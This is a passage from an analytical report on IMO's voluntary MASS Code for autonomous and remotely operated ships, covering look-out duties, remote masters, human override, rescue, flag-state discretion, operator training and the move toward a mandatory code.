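On the broader reading, the duty belongs to the vessel, and the rule doesn't specify who must look out or from where. A remote operator who watches camera feeds and listens through microphones is still using sight and hearing. SOLAS also supports this reading, because it normally requires a ship with a fully enclosed bridge to have a sound reception system, which picks up other ships' signals outside and reproduces them inside. If an officer may hear a foghorn through a loudspeaker on the bridge, it is hard to see why a loudspeaker ashore should be different in principle, although the link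 to shore is much more likely to fail.

Using software alone to keep the look-out is harder to defend, because no person sees or hears anything. Supporters have to argue either that detection by a machine counts as sight or that only the full appraisal matters. The second argument is attractive if the software spots an unlit kayak that a tired officer would miss, but a full appraisal also includes what the people in the kayak are likely to do, which is harder for software to judge.

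Whichever reading is accepted, the look-out must also be "proper". A remote operator would have a weak defence if the cameras could not show a boat that would have been obvious from the bridge. Having people aboard does not guarantee a proper look-out either, as neither *Solong* nor *Stena Immaculate* had a dedicated look-out in patchy visibility.

The MASS Code does not settle the dispute. Paragraph 14.3 allows remote operators to keep a safe watch without being on board, but paragraph 16.2 still requires the ship to comply with the COLREGs, which a voluntary code cannot amend. Until states change Rule 5 or agree on what it means, a court may have to decide after a collision, and courts in different countries may decide differently.

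### What the MASS Code covers

The adopted Code is an annex to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). In the preamble, IMO acknowledges that its existing rules assume a minimum number of people on board. The Code supplements those rules where they don't adequately cover autonomous or remote operation, and gives a MASS no privileges over other ships (8.1.1). It took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary, so nearly every provision uses "should".

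In *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, Morgan (2026) describes the Code as covering four degrees of autonomy, from a crewed ship with decision support to a fully autonomous ship. Those degrees come from IMO's earlier review of its treaties. The adopted chapters deal with each function separately and don't use the degrees.

The Code applies only to cargo ships covered by SOLAS chapter I, generally those of 500 gross tonnage or more on international voyages. This excludes nearly all the ships already working with fewer people. *Estelle* and the Japanese and Norwegian ferries carry passengers, *Yara Birkeland* and *Genbu* sail on domestic routes, and *Reach Remote 1* is far too small. IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller cargo ships as far as practicable, and a government could also apply it to domestic ones. The Korean ore carrier is closer to the kind of ship the Code was written for,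 but it is still a concept study.

### One master, who may be ashore

Every MASS should have a human master who is responsible for it and has the means to intervene, whatever the mode of operation (8.7.3). Several masters may share a voyage, but only one can be responsible at any moment (14.2.1). This allows masters ashore to work in shifts. A master taking over command should first have enough time to understand the situation and get to know the ship.

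Under the Code, the master may be in a ROC unless there are "crew or persons on board", in which case the master should be aboard too. This rule strongly affects how owners can reduce crews. In Kooij's cost model the engineers were the last to leave, but an owner who keeps two engineers aboard must also keep a master. Kongsberg's plan for the Norwegian ships, which moves the master ashore last, fits the rule better. The Belgian barges that a captain steers from shore while deckhands handle the ropes would break the rule if the Code applied to inland vessels.

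Read literally, "persons" includes a technician who boards at sea to mend a pump and a fisherman whom the ship has rescued. IMO probably didn't mean to include the fisherman, since paragraph 21.2.4 provides for rescued people to communicate with a ROC. But the text makes no exception for either person, and a flag state would have to decide how to treat the technician.

The Code also doesn't specify how many ships one master may command. A ROC that runs several ships needs a manning document for each, and a joint plan for watchkeeping that every flag state concerned has approved (5.9.4). Adding a second ship may reopen the approval of the first (6.4.2). When an emergency alarm sounds, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control until the emergency is over (13.4.3). A master with three ships in the same storm could not easily take control of all of them. IMO recognises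 the danger, because abnormal conditions affecting more than one ship should count as alarms (13.4.4).

Morgan writes that keeping a designated master settles who is accountable after an accident, and calls the power to intervene a "hard condition". In a voluntary code, that condition is binding only if the flag state makes it mandatory. Accountability can also be complicated when the master works in a third country. After a collision on the high seas, UNCLOS allows only the flag state or the master's own country to prosecute the master. If an Indian master commanded a Liberian ship from a Norwegian control room, Norway could not prosecute, although the master and probably most of the evidence would be there.

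### Oversight and takeover

Crew and remote operators should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it and override it (8.7.1). They should also "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions, without risk to the task (8.7.2). No simulator experiment has shown that people can do this reliably after hours of uneventful monitoring.

The next provisions are more realistic. Operators should have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation before they take control (8.7.4), and watchkeeping duties should be designed to keep them attentive (14.3). IMO gives no figure for "ample time". A flag state could ask for three minutes, about the average time masters needed in Wróbel's survey, or ten minutes, the time the slowest needed.

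Under paragraph 16.5, the override should be simple, independent of the system it controls, and able to give a person control immediately. An operator can activate it in a second and still need several minutes to work out which way to turn the ship. Someone ashore also can't use it if the data link is down, which is one reason the Code requires fallback states.

In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) says that all this oversight seems to contradict the definition of "autonomous", which is about acting without human intervention. She doubts that a completely autonomous function could exist in practice under the Code, partly because of the manning requirements. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because software can choose a course by itself for a whole watch while somebody keeps the power to stop it, just as a train can run automatically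 with a controller in charge. Friedman was also working from an advance draft and took safe manning to mean people on board, whereas the adopted text allows the required people to be "onboard crew and/or remote operators". Her argument does show that the Code does not provide for a ship that nobody supervises.

### Fire and rescue without a crew

A fire in one compartment essential to controlling the ship may force the ship into a fallback state, but should not leave it out of control. A fire in any other single compartment should not affect control (20.2). The ship needs separate means to detect a fire and to confirm it, so that an operator doesn't flood a compartment with gas because of one faulty sensor. Operators should also be able to monitor the smoke, the temperature in neighbouring spaces and the ship's stability, because water from fire-fighting can make a ship heel.

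These are sensible replacements for a crew member who goes to look. But they deal with a fire once it has started, and Eriksen found that crews often notice the fuel leak before it ignites. Chapter 24 calls for measures to detect machinery faults, and a strict flag state could interpret those faults to include such leaks. The Code also provides for outside fire-fighters, who need information about the ship and a way to talk to the ROC. In mid-ocean, these fire-fighters may be days away, so the fixed equipment has to work without them.

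The rescue duty is harder to meet. The master should have a plan for helping people in distress, and the ship should have a safe place to accommodate them. Rescue equipment on board should be usable "independently of the presence of crew" (21.2.3). A crewless ship could shelter a liferaft from the waves, lower a net, light the water and relay messages to the coastguard. Somebody strong might climb the net, but a person who was unconscious, or whose hands no longer worked after half an hour in cold water, could not.

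Under UNCLOS, a master must go to the rescue only so far as is reasonable, so a remote master who did all this would probably have met the duty. The person in the water would still be worse off than if a crewed ship had come. This may rarely matter in busy waters, but on an empty ocean the nearest ship may be the only one close enough to help. A ship that must keep rescued people warm and safe also needs some of the living space that its designers hoped to remove, which reduces one advantage of going without a crew.

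### What each flag state decides

Paragraph 14.2.2 forbids remote operators from taking on any task that they can't do safely and effectively from a remote operations centre, or that the flag state has decided must be done on board. The IMO does not list these tasks, so one flag state could require an engineer on every ocean crossing while another required nobody.

| Matter | Paragraph | What the flag state decides |
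|---|---|---|
| Use of the Code | 2.1 | Whether the ordinary rules are impracticable or insufficient for this ship |
| Crew | 5.9, 14.2.1 | How many people are needed, and which of them may work ashore |
| Tasks that stay aboard | 14.2.2 | Which tasks these are |
| The watch | 14.1.3 | Whether a ROC counts as directly associated with the bridge or as part of the engine room |
| Renewal of certificates | 14.5.1 | Whether remote work counts as sea service |
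| Evidence of safety | 6.2 | Which criteria the ship has to meet |
| Specific functions, from navigation to machinery | Part III | Which chapters it may waive |

The provision on the watch is IMO's attempt to get round the STCW rule about the chartroom. It allows an officer in another country to count as "present" if the flag state treats the office there as a location directly associated with the bridge. According to IMO's record of the debate, one delegation objected that nobody yet has enough experience of remote centres to decide this, and that the Code should not change binding watchkeeping rules. The working group kept the provision, but with "may", so states don't have to accept it.

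This much discretion is practical because a short, ferry-like cargo route and a Pacific crossing need different crews, but it also lets an owner look for a lenient flag state. The best protection against that is probably inspection in foreign ports, where inspectors can ask to see the ship's certificates and manning document.

### Where the next remote operators will come from

Remote operators should be qualified to at least the STCW level, with additional training in remote operation and in the particular ship (14.4.2). An STCW certificate requires time at sea: a deck officer normally needs at least 12 months for a first certificate, and up to 36 months more as an officer to become master of a large ship. If ships stop carrying officers, newcomers will have nowhere to serve that time.

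Officers renew their certificates every five years, usually by showing recent sea service. Paragraph 14.5.1 allows a flag state to accept remote work instead, but it doesn't let trainees earn a first certificate that way.

A rough estimate of yearly demand helps show when the supply of navigating officers might run out. If one operator post covers three ships day and night, filling it takes about five people, or fewer than two per ship, so 1,000 crewless ships would need at most 2,000 navigating officers ashore. If each stays for 25 years, up to 80 would have to be replaced every year.

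| What the 80 recruits a year need | Places at sea at any time | Crewed ships needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months for a first certificate | 80 trainee places | 40, with two trainees each |
| 36 months more, for a master's certificate | 240 junior officers' jobs | 80, with three junior officers each |

Eighty crewed ships could therefore train the operators of 1,000 crewless ones, as well as the officers they need themselves. On these assumptions, the shipping industry would not run out of training places until it had removed the crews from nearly all its ships. Places would run short much sooner if nobody paid for them. The owner of a crewless fleet saves money by hiring officers whom other companies have trained, and those companies have less reason to take trainees who will leave for an office with regular hours. Officers are already in short supply, so the first remote centres will recruit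 from ships that still need them.

Skill is a harder problem than numbers. An officer who moves ashore at 30 could hold a valid certificate at 60 without having been to sea in between. The certificate would prove that the officer once learned to handle a ship, but nobody knows how much ship sense a person keeps after 30 years at a screen. The officer's experience might also not match the work. Someone who spent four years on large tankers would have learned little about docking a small container ship in a fjord.

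Owners could rotate people between ship and shore while crewed ships remain. Dedicated training ships would work for longer, but they would cost money and carry no cargo. Simulators are cheaper, but Eklund's study of pilots suggests that people gain less tacit knowledge from them.

The STCW level may also be the wrong requirement. Gamers did as well as navigators in NTNU's short takeovers, so a remote operator may not need everything a ship's officer learns. But it would be risky to drop sea experience before anyone knows what it contributes to longer and harder work. The committee has postponed the question. It agreed on general provisions in the voluntary Code, more detailed guidance while governments gather experience, and binding training standards later.

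### The timetable to 2032

Under the road map in annex 17, a mandatory Code would follow the voluntary one and become binding through a new chapter XVI of SOLAS. IMO (2026) gives the main dates.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | The voluntary Code takes effect |
| December 2026 | The committee is to start work on a framework for the "experience-building phase" |
| 2028 | Work on the mandatory Code begins |
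| By 1 July 2030 | IMO adopts the mandatory Code |
| 1 January 2032 | The mandatory Code enters into force |

In the experience-building phase, governments will report how the voluntary Code works in practice. The working group ran out of time to design this phase in May, so as of early December the committee has not decided what data to collect or agreed on a reporting form. It will take this up at its next session, which IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) lists for 14 to 18 December.

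Several delegations called the dates unrealistic and wanted to defer entry into force to 2036. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept it, and may revisit it later. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) describes 2030 and 2032 as the current forecast. A delay would give more time to collect operating data. Even if 50 ships joined the scheme at once, they would have sailed for only about 175 ship-years by mid-2030, far too few to measure how often such ships are lost.

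### What states and seafarers want

Most states supported adoption, but their reasons and concerns differed. Some wanted to avoid rules that would block new technology. Developing countries said they lacked the experts to oversee autonomous ships. One state raised the possibility of strict liability for the more autonomous ships, which means paying for damage even if no one proves fault. It also insisted on its right to regulate these ships' entry into its waters.

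Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through a country's territorial sea, but Friedman explains why coastal states might be wary of a ship covered in cameras. The ship may collect sensitive information without its owner intending it, and the country could then deny that the passage is innocent. Her example is not conclusive, since UNCLOS refers to acts "aimed at" collecting information, but a government that already distrusted the flag state might not care whether the collection was intended.

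The Cook Islands delegation said that the draft Code paid too little attention to the human element. It asked how IMO would ensure a fair transition to other work for the many seafarers who might lose their jobs, particularly those from developing countries. The Code does not answer this question, and it may be the wrong place to do so because it is a safety code.

The International Transport Workers' Federation and the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations attend IMO as observers, so they can speak and submit papers but cannot vote. Seafarers' unions have been sceptical of unmanned ships for years. In a survey the Nautilus Federation published in 2018, more than 80 per cent of the maritime professionals who replied saw such ships as a threat to safety at sea. The Code protects some of what unions and shipmasters care about. It requires remote operators to have seafarers'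 qualifications and proper rest, and the master keeps overriding authority, but it does not guarantee that anyone stays on board.

### National routes off the ship

The Code does not cover most of the ships now in service, so national authorities still decide most real cases. The proof they ask for varies from one authority to another.

| Place | What the authority asks for | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
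| Norway | A description of the operation, risk analyses, independent verification, then trials in stages | *Reach Remote 1* works uncrewed; cargo ships and ferries keep crews |
| United Kingdom | Compliance with a code for small unmanned vessels, or case-by-case evidence of equal safety | Has accepted Norway's certificate for *Reach Remote 1* |
| Japan | Inspection of the autonomous system | Four ships have passed, all with people aboard |
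| United States | The Coast Guard's judgement of the crew a ship needs | No general route to an uncrewed merchant ship |
| European inland waterways | An exemption for a particular trial | Some captains steer from shore, often with a reduced crew aboard |

Norway's 2020 guidance follows IMO's procedure for unusual designs, as the MASS Code now does. The company has to show that its solution is as safe as following the rule it replaces. In practice the authority has also wanted to see each stage work before allowing the next, as it did with *Reach Remote 1*. This is slow but produces evidence about the actual ship.

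Britain has gone furthest in writing rules for small craft. Its workboat code, in force since December 2023, includes an annex on remotely operated unmanned vessels under 24 metres, so builders can design to known requirements instead of negotiating each one. Larger or more unusual vessels go through a separate process for innovative technology, where the owner has to show that the vessel is equally safe.

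Japan inspects the equipment more formally than the others, but passing the inspection doesn't remove anyone from the ship, because a separate law determines which officers a ship must carry. This cautious approach lets the government learn how well the software works while officers are still there to correct it. But it reveals little about what would happen if a pump broke or a passenger was injured with no crew on board.

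In the United States, the Coast Guard specifies the required crew on an inspected ship's certificate, and other laws regulate watches and officers' licences. An owner who wanted to run a ship with no one on board would have to satisfy several statutes or get them changed. In 2022, Congress created a limited pilot programme for remotely controlled or autonomous vessels that recover rockets at sea.

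On the Rhine, the minimum crew depends on the vessel's length, its equipment and how many hours a day it sails. Companies that want to steer vessels from shore need an exemption. Flanders changed its law in 2019 to allow trials of shore-based steering on its waterways. Authorities can quickly withdraw an exemption if something goes wrong. An exemption is also a poor basis for investment, because the company can't be sure of keeping it.

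### "Expected of a conventional ship"

IMO's test for approving a MASS is whether it meets the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship" (1.3.1, 6.2 and 7.1). Morgan considers this equivalence perhaps the most important idea in the Code. It stops owners from arguing that a ship with nobody on board can be built to a lower standard, and opponents from demanding perfect safety, which no crewed ship achieves.

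The phrase doesn't specify which conventional ship to compare with. A 25-year-old coaster and a new container ship are both conventional, and they differ greatly in safety. The fairest comparison is with the ship the MASS would replace, on the same route with the same cargo, but the Code doesn't require this comparison.

"Expected" is also ambiguous, because it can mean what the rules require of crews or what crews actually do. The law requires an officer on a night watch to be awake with the watch alarm on, but on *NCL Salten* the officer was asleep and the alarm was off. A developer will want a MASS to be compared with ships as they are really run, while a cautious regulator will want it compared with ships run according to the rules. If the aim is to reduce accidents, the developer has the better argument, since a MASS that was safer than real crews but less safe than ideal ones would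 still save lives. But that comparison needs good figures on how often real crews prevent accidents, which nobody has.

A crewless ship can also be as safe overall as a crewed one while putting different people at risk. If it has fewer collisions but worse fires, somebody has to decide whether one makes up for the other. Paragraph 7.1 directs the risk assessment to people on board, the environment and the ship. When nobody is on board, that list omits the people most likely to die, who are in other boats. Other paragraphs mention other ships and human life in general (8.4.3 and 9.1), so a careful flag state would include these people. It should count their deaths separately, because in a combined total, fewer deaths among seafarers could offset more deaths among fishermen.
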